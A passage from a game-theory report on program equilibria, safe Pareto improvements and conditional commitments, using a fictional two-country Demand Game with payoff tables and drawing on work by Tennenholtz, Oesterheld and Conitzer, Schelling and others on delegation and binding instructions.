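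Tennenholtz's main theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that players can produce by randomising their strategies independently and that give each player at least their threat point. His proof uses the same kind of program as Oesterheld and Conitzer's, but when all the program texts match, each program plays a strategy chosen in advance.

In the Demand Game, this theorem supports every efficient division, from (2, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 2). Suppose Bobbesia plays RM, while Aliceland plays DM with probability s and RM otherwise. The expected payoffs are then 1 + s for Aliceland and 1 − s for Bobbesia, so varying s gives every division that favours Aliceland. Swapping the roles gives the divisions that favour Bobbesia.

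Other games need coordinated randomness. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, each player fights or relinquishes. Each gets 2 if both fight and 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If each fights independently with probability x, each player's expected payoff is 2x² + 10x(1 − x), which reaches its maximum of 3.125 at x = 5/8. If they could toss a coin to decide who fights, each would expect 5.

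Kalai and colleagues show that conditional commitments can produce this coin toss without an outside referee. Each player submits a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the commitment devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the remainder to draw an outcome from the plan. As long as one player picks a number at random, the remainder is random too, so the other player cannot influence the draw. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions, which each has chosen by a rule that holds the other to their threat point. In any finite two-player game, these devices let the players reach all payoffs that are possible with coordinated randomness and give each player at least their threat point. The players can still decline to commit and play the original game.

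The result extends to players with private information, such as how much oil their own country needs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) proves that conditional commitments can then reach all feasible payoffs that meet two conditions. No player may gain by acting as if their private information were different, and each player, given what they know, must expect at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

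Folk theorems support too many outcomes. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They think the two are fairly likely to do so if they can talk first. Sauerberg and Oesterheld are less hopeful about games like Chicken. In these games, the disagreement about default play that blocked the coin-toss treaty can also block any other division, even one that an equilibrium would support.

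Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's instruction, the parliaments have to agree on the refraining game, but the commissions still settle who gets the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the Demand Game has only one SPI that changes anything, so the parliaments have no choice of SPI to argue about. Some games have several such SPIs. For example, each country might have a further action, DL′, which works like DL except that Aliceland gets the desert peacefully if both countries choose it. Aliceland would then prefer an SPI that uses DL′, Bobbesia would prefer the original one, and the parliaments would again have something to bargain over.

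### Other equilibria remain

The conditional instruction makes joint restraint an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection is still a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the opponent's program always defects, a player can do no better than defect.

Even so, a player loses nothing by making the offer. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which the spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, a flexible lawyer or no lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used above, a flexible lawyer earns a client 3 against another flexible lawyer, while a tough one earns 2. Against any other opponent, the two do equally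 well. Hiring the flexible lawyer therefore *weakly dominates* hiring the tough one, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better.

The Demand Game is more complicated because a tough instruction can make the other side give way. The table below adds the conditional instruction and "always DM" to the earlier meta-game, using this report's own calculations from Oesterheld and Conitzer's payoffs. It assumes that the representatives are responsive, that they play the mixed equilibrium when both have the default or both have orders to refrain, and that only an identical instruction meets the condition. Aliceland picks the row, and its payoff comes first.

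| | Refrain unconditionally | Default | Refrain if matched, else DM | Always DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refrain unconditionally** | 1, 1 | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| **Default** | 5, −5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Refrain if matched, else DM** | 5, −5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **Always DM** | 5, −5 | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 |

If both parliaments give the conditional instruction, each country gets 1. A country that switches does worse, getting 0 with the default, −3 with "always DM" and −5 with unconditional restraint, so this is an equilibrium.

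In two other equilibria, neither parliament randomises. In one, Aliceland orders "always DM" and Bobbesia gives the default instruction. Bob reads Alice's orders and stays at home, so Aliceland gets 2 and Bobbesia gets 0. Aliceland cannot get more than 2 against the default, and Bobbesia cannot get more than 0 when invasion is certain. In the other equilibrium, the countries swap roles.

It is no longer an equilibrium for both countries to give the default instruction, because either could raise its payoff from 0.75 to 2 by ordering "always DM". If the parliaments had only these two instructions, they would themselves be playing Chicken. Each would like to commit to the desert while the other leaves its commission free to give way, but both would suffer if they both committed.

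The conditional instruction offers a way out of this contest. It earns the same as "always DM" against every instruction in the table except another conditional instruction, against which it earns 1 instead of −3. A parliament that intends to demand the desert can therefore add the condition without doing worse against any instruction in the table. If both parliaments rule out "always DM" for this reason, the conditional instruction does at least as well as the default in every remaining column: 5 against 5, 2 against 0.75, and 1 against 0. The tie doesn't matter because neither parliament would refrain unconditionally anyway. Joint restraint is then the only remaining outcome.

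This is probably the best argument that the parliaments would arrive at joint restraint, but it has two weak points. First, it removes an instruction that is only weakly dominated. If Aliceland is sure that Bobbesia will give the default instruction, "always DM" and the conditional instruction both earn Aliceland 2, so it has no reason to prefer the conditional one.

The parliaments must also choose at the same time. Suppose Aliceland can commit first and Bobbesia sees its instruction before choosing. If Aliceland orders "always DM", Bobbesia's best reply is the default and Aliceland gets 2. If Aliceland gives the conditional instruction, Bobbesia's best reply is to match it and Aliceland gets only 1, so a country that can reliably move first would rather leave the condition out.

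If the representatives are not responsive, "always DM" is less attractive, because Bob then invades a quarter of the time even when he could have read that Alice was certain to invade. Aliceland gets −3 × 1/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 0.75 from "always DM", the same as it gets if both countries give the default instruction, so both giving the default is an equilibrium again. Joint conditional restraint is also still an equilibrium, because a country that switches to the default now gets −0.75, and one that switches to "always DM" still gets −3.

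### Choosing the fallback

An order to invade every neighbour whose instruction doesn't match is harsh. A parliament might instead prefer its commission to go back to playing the original game as well as it can.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* builds its programs this way. Each of its *renegotiation programs* contains an ordinary program, the default, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. When two renegotiation programs meet, they compute what their default programs would do against each other. If both rules replace the result with the same improvement, each program plays its part of that improvement. Otherwise each does what its default program would have done.

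A conditional instruction that reverts to the default does deter Bobbesia from giving the default instruction. If Aliceland gives this version and Bobbesia gives the default, both commissions play the original game. By the definition of an SPI, Bobbesia cannot be better off than if it had complied. Under the mixed equilibrium, it gets 0.75 instead of 1.

But Bobbesia could also order "always DM". The table, again calculated for this report, shows what Bobbesia gets from several instructions under each of Aliceland's fallbacks. It assumes that Alice and Bob are either both responsive or both unresponsive.

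| Bobbesia's instruction | Fallback DM, responsive | Fallback DM, not responsive | Fallback default, responsive | Fallback default, not responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same conditional instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Default | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always RM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always DM | −3 | −3 | **2** | 0.75 |

Every deviation leaves Bobbesia with 0 or less if the fallback is DM. If the fallback is the default, however, a responsive Alice reads that Bob is certain to invade and does best for her country by staying at home. Bobbesia then gets 2 instead of 1, and Aliceland gets 0. Bobbesia can thus exploit the same skill that makes Alice worth appointing, so joint restraint is not an equilibrium when the fallback is the default and the representatives are responsive.

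An unresponsive Alice invades a quarter of the time whatever Bob's orders are, so "always DM" earns Bobbesia only 0.75, less than the 1 it gets by complying. But complying is better only if she invades often enough. If both commissions invade with probability p by default, complying is worth 1 to Bobbesia for any p, because it is equally likely to win or lose the desert. "Always DM" is worth 2 − 5p, so Bobbesia does better by deviating when p is below 1/5, even though Alice is unresponsive.

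*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives an example of the same temptation. Two people let AI assistants agree on a time for a meeting. Each person has a favourite slot but would rather meet in the other's than not meet at all. If each thinks the other's program will probably give way to a program that insists on a single slot, both submit programs that insist, and they never meet.

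A conditional instruction that reverts to the default does not expose Aliceland to any exploitation that the plain default instruction would have avoided. If Bobbesia orders "always DM", Aliceland gets 0 from a responsive Alice, the same as it would get under the plain default. The condition also weakens Bobbesia's incentive to give that order, though it does not remove it. Bobbesia gains 1.25 by ordering "always DM" against the plain default, moving from 0.75 to 2, but only 1 against the conditional instruction.

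Renegotiation can also benefit a player who wants to be tough. A country's default program could be "always DM". If the country adds a willingness to renegotiate, it still gets 2 from an opponent who gives way. If two such programs meet, and both name peace between armed countries as the replacement for war, each country gets 1 instead of −3. The paper proves that under mild assumptions each player prefers some renegotiation program to a program that never renegotiates. These assumptions include that players are certain nobody will punish them merely for being willing to renegotiate, and that they choose renegotiation when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. The result covers only whether to add renegotiation to a given default program, so players may still choose aggressive defaults.

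DM deters more, but it leads to a worse outcome when something goes wrong. If Bobbesia orders "always DM" anyway, Aliceland gets −3, whereas a responsive Alice would have secured 0. And if both parliaments intend to refrain but their instructions don't enable either commission to recognise the other's, both commissions invade.

A parliament can choose something in between. Tennenholtz's programs may randomise, so the fallback could be to play DM with probability p and RM otherwise, regardless of Bob's orders. Alice would have to follow this rule even if she could see that Bob was certain to invade. Against it, Bobbesia gets 2 − 5p from DM and 1 − p from RM. When p is at least 1/4, RM is at least as good for Bobbesia as DM, so the most it can get by deviating is 1 − p. The next table, also calculated for this report, compares some values of p:

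| Probability of DM in the fallback | Most that a deviator can get | Aliceland's payoff against "always DM" | Each country's payoff if both use this fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | −2.25 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

If both parliaments expect the refraining game to be worth 1, a fallback with p = 1/4 is enough to deter every deviation, and a failure to match leaves both countries with 0.75, as in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. But if Bobbesia's parliament thinks that Bob will usually give way, and expects only 0.3 from the refraining game, it would rather deviate and take 0.75. To deter it, Aliceland would have to set p above 0.7, and then a failure to match would mean war about half the time or more. Only p = 1 deters Bobbesia whatever it expects, so a parliament that cannot tell what the other side believes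 about the commissions has reason to choose DM.

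## When an unconditional instruction is enough

A conditional instruction works only if each commission can recognise the other's orders, and a failure to recognise them can lead to war. A parliament could avoid this risk if it found an instruction that is safe to give whatever the other side has ordered.

In some games, an unconditional instruction is enough. A player can hold back unilaterally if the other side would then gain by holding back too. A player can also bind an agent to a demand so firmly that the other side has to give way, or change the agent's preferences so that it cooperates only with agents that will cooperate too. None of these approaches requires an instruction that refers to the other player's instruction, but all of them run into difficulty in the Demand Game.

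### Restraint that the other side rewards

The simplest example is Oesterheld and Conitzer's Temptation Game. Two robots share a resource, which Player 2's robot manages. Player 1's robot can give in to temptation and steal from it (T) or refrain (R). Player 2's robot can control access tightly (C) or leave it free (F).

| | C (control) | F (free access) |
|---|---|---|
| **T** (steal) | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
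| **R** (refrain) | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

T strictly dominates R, since 1 is more than 0 and 5 is more than 4. Player 2 therefore expects theft and chooses control, which gives him 2 instead of 1. By default the players get 1 and 2.

Suppose Player 1 publicly orders her robot to play R unconditionally. Player 2 then gets 0 from control and 4 from free access, so he chooses free access and both players get 4.

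Aliceland also gave up dominant actions when it ordered restraint, but with the opposite result. Bobbesia gains by raising an army against a neighbour that has none, whereas Player 2 wastes effort if he guards against a robot that will not steal.

Player 1 needs no new method to reach this outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if she moved first, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium would be R followed by F. Their Complicated Temptation Game adds a choice that she cannot settle by working out which actions are dominated. Each robot must also work on Project 1 or Project 2, and both robots are more effective on the same project.

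| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** (steal, Project 1) | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **T2** (steal, Project 2) | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **R1** (refrain, Project 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **R2** (refrain, Project 2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

Stealing still dominates refraining, and once Player 2 expects theft, control dominates free access. This leaves the top left quarter of the table, where both robots want to work on the same project, but Player 1 prefers Project 2 and Player 2 prefers Project 1. (The story accompanying the table reverses these preferences, but the argument depends only on the payoffs.) As in Chicken, nobody can say which equilibrium the robots will reach, or whether they will reach one.

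Player 1 can improve on this by herself. She orders her robot to choose between R1 and R2 and to pursue the following payoffs. Player 2's robot keeps all its actions and its true payoffs.

| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** (refrain, Project 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 | 1, 2 |
| **R2** (refrain, Project 2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

Free access now dominates control for Player 2, so the robots play the right half of the table. For Player 1's robot, this half has the same payoffs as the top left quarter of the original game. For Player 2's, every payoff is exactly 1 higher. The two games are therefore isomorphic, and under the assumptions about representatives the robots will play them in matching ways:

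| Default play | Play under the new order | True payoffs, default | True payoffs, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, C1 | R1, F1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| T1, C2 | R1, F2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| T2, C1 | R2, F1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| T2, C2 | R2, F2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both players gain in every row. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *unilateral* SPI, because only one player changes her instruction. The others can give the default instruction, or even see her instruction and then choose their own actions without a representative.

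The false payoffs serve the same purpose here as the false −3 in the refraining instruction. If Player 1's robot had her true payoffs, it would get 3 from R1 whichever project the other robot chose, and 2 or 5 from R2. That would be a different game from the default one, and in its mixed equilibrium Player 2's robot would choose Project 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 3/4, so Player 1 could no longer count on matching play.

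Ruling out stealing lowers Player 1's threat point from 1.75 to 0, because Player 2 could then hold her to 0 by keeping tight control. Aliceland also lowered its threat point when it gave up its army, and Bobbesia profits from that weakness. Player 2, however, would only hurt himself by keeping tight control, since he would also get 0, while free access gives him at least 2.

### Why Aliceland cannot improve matters alone

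Oesterheld and Conitzer's procedure for finding a unilateral SPI strips the original game of dominated actions, matches the remaining actions with others, and then checks three things:

- Every matched outcome is at least as good for every player in true payoffs.
- For each player who has not changed their instruction, the true payoffs in the matched outcomes are a positive multiple of the old ones plus a constant.
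- Once the dominated actions are gone from the new game, only the matched actions remain.

If Aliceland alone gives the refraining instruction, matching DM with DL and RM with RL passes the first check but fails the other two. Bobbesia's true payoffs from the four outcomes change from −3, 0, 2 and 1 to 1, 0, 2 and 1, and multiplying by one number and adding another cannot turn the first list into the second. More seriously, DL and RL are not the actions that remain for Bob, because his armed actions still dominate them.

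No other order does better. Bob will arm regardless of Alice's instructions, so Aliceland gets −5 whenever it has no army. Any improvement would have to come from the four outcomes in which both countries are armed. Replacing (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) with another of these outcomes would make at least one country worse off, so all three must stay as they are, which leaves no outcome to replace war.

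The search can be slow in larger games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a unilateral SPI of this kind is NP-complete even for two players, so no known method is fast for all large games. The difficulty depends mostly on how many actions remain once the dominated ones are removed, so a large game that reduces to a small one is still manageable.

### What stops a lone committer from taking more

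One objection to unilateral SPIs is that if only Player 1 can commit, she has no reason to care about Player 2's payoff. She could act as a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits first and chooses whatever brings the most favourable reply. In the Complicated Temptation Game, she could order R2. Player 2's best reply is F2, which gives Player 1 a certain payoff of 5. Under the unilateral SPI, she gets 5 only if the robots settle on Project 2, and otherwise 3 or 2.

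She could get even more by ordering her robot to randomise, playing T2 slightly less than three times in five and R2 otherwise. F2 then gives Player 2 a little over 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, and C2 gives him a little under 2 × 3/5 = 1.2, so he still leaves access free. She gets almost 6 × 3/5 + 5 × 2/5 = 5.6. Player 2 gets about 1.2, compared with the 1.75 he would have averaged if the robots had played the mixed equilibrium by default.

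Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the objection is right in many situations, but they describe two in which it fails. In the first, Player 2 lacks the fine control over an agent that an SPI needs but is still committed in a cruder way. For example, people who feel cheated often retaliate at their own expense, and others know it. In the second, Player 2 has a reputation to look after. He wants people to know that he resists coercion, whereas a reputation for going along with unilateral SPIs would usually benefit him.

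A resentful Player 2 might well find the randomised order unfair, since it leaves him with about 1.2. He has less reason to complain if Player 1 simply orders R2, which gives him 3. That is worse than the default only if the robots would otherwise have settled on Project 1 and earned him 4. He would also have to give up those 3 points to punish her. So the reply works better against the randomised order than against a plain order of R2. It also requires Player 2 to accept the SPI and resist the other orders, so his response is conditional even though Player 1's instruction is not.

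### Binding an agent to a demand

An unconditional instruction can also commit a player to a demand rather than to holding back. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling starts from situations in which both sides would rather agree than not, but more for one means less for the other. Whatever a player insists on, the other knows that the player would take less if necessary. Schelling's answer is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work in five years of negotiations over foreign aid and military matters.

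His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer would like to pay only $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth. He can truthfully say he would refuse it, and the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

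An agent can serve the same purpose. Suppose a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, haggling with the agent is useless. Schelling finds the same tactic in public life. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks to show the employer that they would lose their posts if they settled for less. An American government bound by a law it cannot change in time is in a stronger bargaining position than one free to make the best deal it can.

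"Always DM" in the Demand Game is an instruction of this type, and Bobbesia cannot exploit it. Bobbesia is vulnerable because the default instruction leaves Bob free to do whatever is best for his country, and once Alice is certain to invade, the best he can do is give way.

Schelling also saw the danger in this. He imagines a society in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so the first person to make a firm offer wins. But if people bargain by letter and a promise binds once signed, both may sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the same problem with two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit before learning of the other's commitment.

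In the Demand Game, two orders of "always DM" give each country −3. To work out how likely this is in a simple case, suppose each parliament chooses between "always DM" and the default, neither sees the other's choice in time, and the commissions read both instructions. If Bobbesia orders "always DM" with probability r, Aliceland's expected payoff from ordering it too is −3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 − 5r. Its expected payoff from the default is 0 × r + 0.75(1 − r), if two commissions with default instructions play the mixed equilibrium. The two payoffs are equal at r = 5/17, or about 29%.

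If both parliaments randomise in this way, each country's expected payoff is 9/17, or about 0.53, and the probability of war is 2/17, nearly 12%. If neither parliament could bind its commission, each country's expected payoff would be 0.75 and the probability of war would be 1/16, about 6%. The power to make hard demands helps a country when only that country has it, but here both countries have it and both are worse off.

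A less rigid commitment may avoid the deadlock. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models players who can still concede, but at a cost, and their demands determine how strongly that cost commits them. Players who are familiar with each other agree at once. As the cost of conceding becomes very high, the model predicts a single division, in which the two players' gains from agreement are in a fixed proportion. The model also has equilibria in which agreement comes late. Its players can respond to each other because they can still concede, whereas an Alice with orders to play DM cannot respond when she reads that Bob has the same orders.

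### Changing what the representative wants

Schelling mentions that an agent can also be useful because it has its own reasons to be firm. A motorist's threat to go to court over an accident may not be believable, but an insurance company's is, because the company has to think of its reputation in later cases. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) quotes his remark that it can be rational to select irrational agents. An original player might choose an agent who likes to cooperate, as long as the agent does not like it too much.

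Amartya Sen described suitable preferences in 1974, and the sociologist Werner Raub later made them part of a formal theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, a representative with *Assurance Game preferences* pursues these payoffs instead of the true ones:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The true payoffs are 3 for joint cooperation and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. Here the two are swapped, so the representative likes joint cooperation best but still prefers to defect against a defector.

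Suppose Player 1 gives her representative Assurance Game preferences. If Player 2 leaves his representative with the true payoffs, that representative will defect. Player 1's representative can see this and defects too, so both players get 2, as they would have by default. If Player 2 also chooses Assurance Game preferences, joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium between the representatives and gives both original players 3. Player 2 therefore does better to choose the same preferences, even though Player 1's instruction is only a list of payoffs and doesn't refer to Player 2's instruction.

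Joint defection is also an equilibrium between the two representatives. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the original players could reasonably expect cooperation, since both representatives prefer it to joint defection. But each representative needs some trust in the other to cooperate. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from cooperating and 3p + 2(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good only if p is at least 1/2.

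Raub (1990), in *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations*, extends the idea to any number of players and to other games in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off than they could be. The players first choose which preferences to adopt and then play the game. He shows that, under fairly general conditions, it is an *ε-equilibrium* for all of them to choose a generalised form of Assurance Game preferences. This is slightly weaker than a Nash equilibrium because a player may be able to gain by deviating, but only by a small amount, at most ε.

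Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as an early form of program equilibrium, with payoffs in place of a programming language. They see two differences from their own work. First, the purpose of Raub's preferences is stability, while the SPIs in their paper rely on a separate device for stability, such as a comparison of texts. Second, Raub assumes that the original players know what will happen by default, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This assumption matters more in the Demand Game, where the parliaments cannot predict the default outcome.

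They also suggest, without working it out, that Assurance Game preferences could take the place of the comparison of texts. In the Demand Game, the parliaments might leave all four actions open and have Alice and Bob pursue the true payoffs, except when neither country has an army. In that case these payoffs apply:

| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | 3, 3 | 8, 6 |
| **RL** | 6, 8 | 7, 7 |

This is the refraining game with 6 added to every number, so it is still isomorphic to the game between two armed countries. Alice wants to do as Bob does. If she is sure that he will have no army, she gets at least 6 from her best unarmed action and 5 by arming. If she is sure that he will be armed, she gets at least 0 with an army and −5 without one.

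Bobbesia gains nothing by giving Bob the default instruction instead. Bob would arm, Alice would expect this and arm too, and they would play the top left quarter for the true payoffs. But if Bobbesia ordered "always DM", Alice would stay at home and Bobbesia would get 2. A conditional instruction that falls back on the default has the same weakness.

Aliceland can remove it by raising Alice's payoff for war from −3 to 1. Alice would then rather fight than let an invader have the desert, so Bobbesia could get at most 0 by arming. As with a fallback of DM, the drawback is that the commissions go to war if both have these preferences and each expects the other to arm.

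Alice cannot tell from the preferences whether Bob will be armed. No action is strictly dominated any more, so the assumption about dominated actions no longer implies that the commissions will disarm. They have a reason to disarm, because every unarmed outcome gives both of them more than any armed one. But suppose Alice's payoff for war is still −3 and she expects Bob to make his demand a quarter of the time, whether or not he has an army. She then has to be about 77% sure that he will disarm before she does the same.

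A larger bonus for disarming would lower that figure, but it would also make Alice more willing to put her country at risk, since Aliceland still loses 5 if she is wrong. With a comparison of texts, she does not have to guess.

### Pay that depends on results

Even if a parliament can't choose what Alice wants, it can choose what to pay her for. Economists who study *strategic delegation* look at what happens when owners hire managers under public contracts to compete on their behalf. Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic delegation* points out that a pay scheme works as a commitment if others can observe it and nobody can reverse it.

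The standard example is a *Cournot duopoly*, in which two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. Suppose the profit on each unit is 60 minus the firms' total output. If both managers maximise their own firm's profit, each firm produces 20 units and earns 20 × 20 = 400. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 15 units and earns 15 × 30 = 450. But if one firm produces 15 units, the other can earn about 506 by producing 22.5.

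Owners can change this by paying for something other than profit. As Potters and Yang explain, owners have an incentive to reward sales as well, because a manager with such a contract produces more and the rival then cuts back. If only one owner does it, the best she can achieve is 30 units against 15, which gives her firm 450 and the other 225. Like "always DM", the contract makes a demand and relies on the other side to yield. If both owners do it, neither gets what she wanted:

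| Managers' contracts | Units per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both reward profit only | 20 | 400 |
| Both also reward sales | 24 | 288 |
| Both reward matching the rival's output | 15 | 450 |

The figure of 24 follows from a formula in Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* for contracts based on a firm's own revenues and costs. The paper also explains how a richer contract can lead to the last row. Each owner picks the point she likes best on the rival manager's reaction curve. She will pick 15 units only if the rival manager responds to one more unit from her firm by producing one more himself.

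Suppose the rival does so. If her firm produces q units, so does his, and her profit is q(60 − 2q), which is highest at q = 15. She could have her manager produce 22.5 units, but the rival would also produce 22.5, and her profit would drop to about 338. The contract removes the temptation without mentioning her contract, because it only has to reward the rival manager according to what both firms do.

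If both managers matched each other at every level of output, any equal pair of quantities would suit them, so the contracts must also single out 15. Polo and Tedeschi's condition allows this because it fixes the managers' reactions only near the chosen point.

In Bade, Haeringer and Renou's model, two players who commit to intervals can never both hold back from their best replies. With pay schemes, both firms can hold back, as they do at 15 units each. An interval only limits what a player may do, but a pay scheme can also change how an agent reacts to the other side within those limits.

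Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) prove in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome of the game (one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off) can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. Polo and Tedeschi extend this to inefficient outcomes that give every owner and manager at least what they could secure otherwise. Their proof allows pay to depend on both managers' actions. They admit that such contracts are rare, but observe that pay based on revenues, costs and a rival's profits can have the same effect.

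With so many possible outcomes, the parties again have to agree on one. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* lets the owners of a Cournot duopoly renegotiate their managers' contracts before these become common knowledge. The owners can then coordinate on any outcome that gives them at least the profit they would earn under delegation without renegotiation, up to the highest joint profit. The equilibrium without renegotiation is their threat point, much like the fallback for two parliaments.

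Aliceland and Bobbesia can achieve the same result through pay, by using the altered payoffs for the Demand Game as a pay scale for Alice and Bob. This would work only if Alice and Bob could see each other's contracts and the parliaments could not change them in secret.

### What has to respond to Bobbesia's choice

In these examples, Aliceland cannot disarm safely if Alice will do the same thing whatever Bobbesia orders. Suppose she leaves the army at home with probability u in every case. If Bob raises an army and stays at home, Bobbesia gets at least 5u. If he does not raise one, Bobbesia gets at most 2u − 5(1 − u). Raising an army therefore gains Bobbesia at least 3u + 5(1 − u), which is never less than 3, so it will arm however Alice's instruction is worded.

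The wording matters much less if Alice's behaviour does change with Bobbesia's choice. A clause about Bob's instruction can make it change, but so can payoffs that make her want to arm if Bobbesia arms and disarm if it disarms. In either case, she needs some evidence of what Bob will do, and his instruction, his preferences and his pay are not equally good evidence.

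## What the condition should test

A conditional instruction has to tell Alice what to look for in Bob's orders. She could check whether they are worded the same as her own, or whether they will lead Bob to leave his army at home. She could also check only whether Bobbesia would replace a war with the same peaceful outcome as Aliceland would. Any of these tests could reject orders that were meant to match, and Alice would then invade a country that wanted peace. It could also accept orders that let Bob keep an army, in which case Aliceland gets −5.

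### Matching text

Oesterheld and Conitzer use Tennenholtz's test, which compares the two texts character by character. A computer can do this without understanding either text, and Bobbesia cannot cheat by copying Aliceland's instruction, because a perfect copy restrains Bob too. The test is also symmetric, so if both commissions read correctly, either both find a match or neither does.

The drawback is that the test rejects almost everything. An extra space, a renamed variable or a different programming language makes two harmless instructions count as different. The players' names can do the same, since Aliceland's text would contain "if Bobbesia" where Bobbesia's contains "if Aliceland", unless each program receives its player's number as an input. For human commissions, Oesterheld and Conitzer require only that the other contract be "analogous", so someone has to judge which contracts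 qualify.

A parliament that wants to accept any text that does the same thing as its own has no general way to recognize such texts, because no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. The parliaments can instead agree on an exact text beforehand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, describes the choice of a programming language as a pure coordination problem, in which the players need to make the same choice but have no reason to disagree about which one. Agreeing beforehand helps parliaments that are in contact, but not those that each had the idea separately and wrote it down in their own words.

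### The price of a failed match

Suppose both parliaments give the conditional instruction with DM as the fallback, and that with probability e neither commission recognises the other's orders. Both then invade. If the commissions play the mixed equilibrium whenever the match succeeds, each country's expected payoff is

(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−3) = 1 − 4e.

The default is worth 0.75, so the conditional instruction beats it only if e is below 1/16.

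This is also the probability of war under the default. As long as both countries are armed or both are unarmed, their payoffs add up to 2 in every outcome except war, so the average payoff is 1 minus four times the probability of war. Wars result from the commissions' clashing demands under the default and from failed matches under the conditional instruction. The countries therefore gain on average only if their instructions fail to match less often than their commissions would have fought.

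A milder fallback makes failures cheaper. If the fallback is to play DM with probability p and RM otherwise, a failed match leads to war with probability p², and the conditional instruction beats the default if ep² is below 1/16:

| Probability of DM in the fallback | The instruction beats the default if e is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 (about 6%) |
| 3/4 | 1/9 (about 11%) |
| 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 1 |

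So a parliament that doubts the test has reason to choose a mild fallback, although only the harshest one deters Bobbesia whatever it expects.

It is worse if only one side recognises the other. If Alice finds a match and Bob does not, she leaves her army at home, he invades, and Aliceland gets −5. Suppose each commission independently misses a true match with probability f. Each country's expected payoff is then

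(1 − f)² × 1 + f(1 − f) × (5 − 5) + f² × (−3) = 1 − 2f − 2f².

This average is above 0.75 as long as f is below about 11%, a higher limit than the one on joint failures. But with f at 11%, each country has a nearly 10% chance of ending up unarmed against an invader, which is worse than −3, the lowest payoff under default play. The instruction would then no longer be a *safe* improvement for either country. The parliaments can rule out one-sided failures by making a single comparison that binds both commissions, as a jointly signed contract does.

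### Proving what the other program will do

A test of behaviour would let differently worded instructions match. The obvious test is for Aliceland's program to run Bobbesia's and check the output. But if Bobbesia's program does the same, it runs Aliceland's, which runs Bobbesia's again, and so on, so neither program ever reaches an answer.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014) avoid the loop by having each program analyze the other without running it. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent's program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

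It isn't obvious that two FairBots would cooperate, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. The argument that they do relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.

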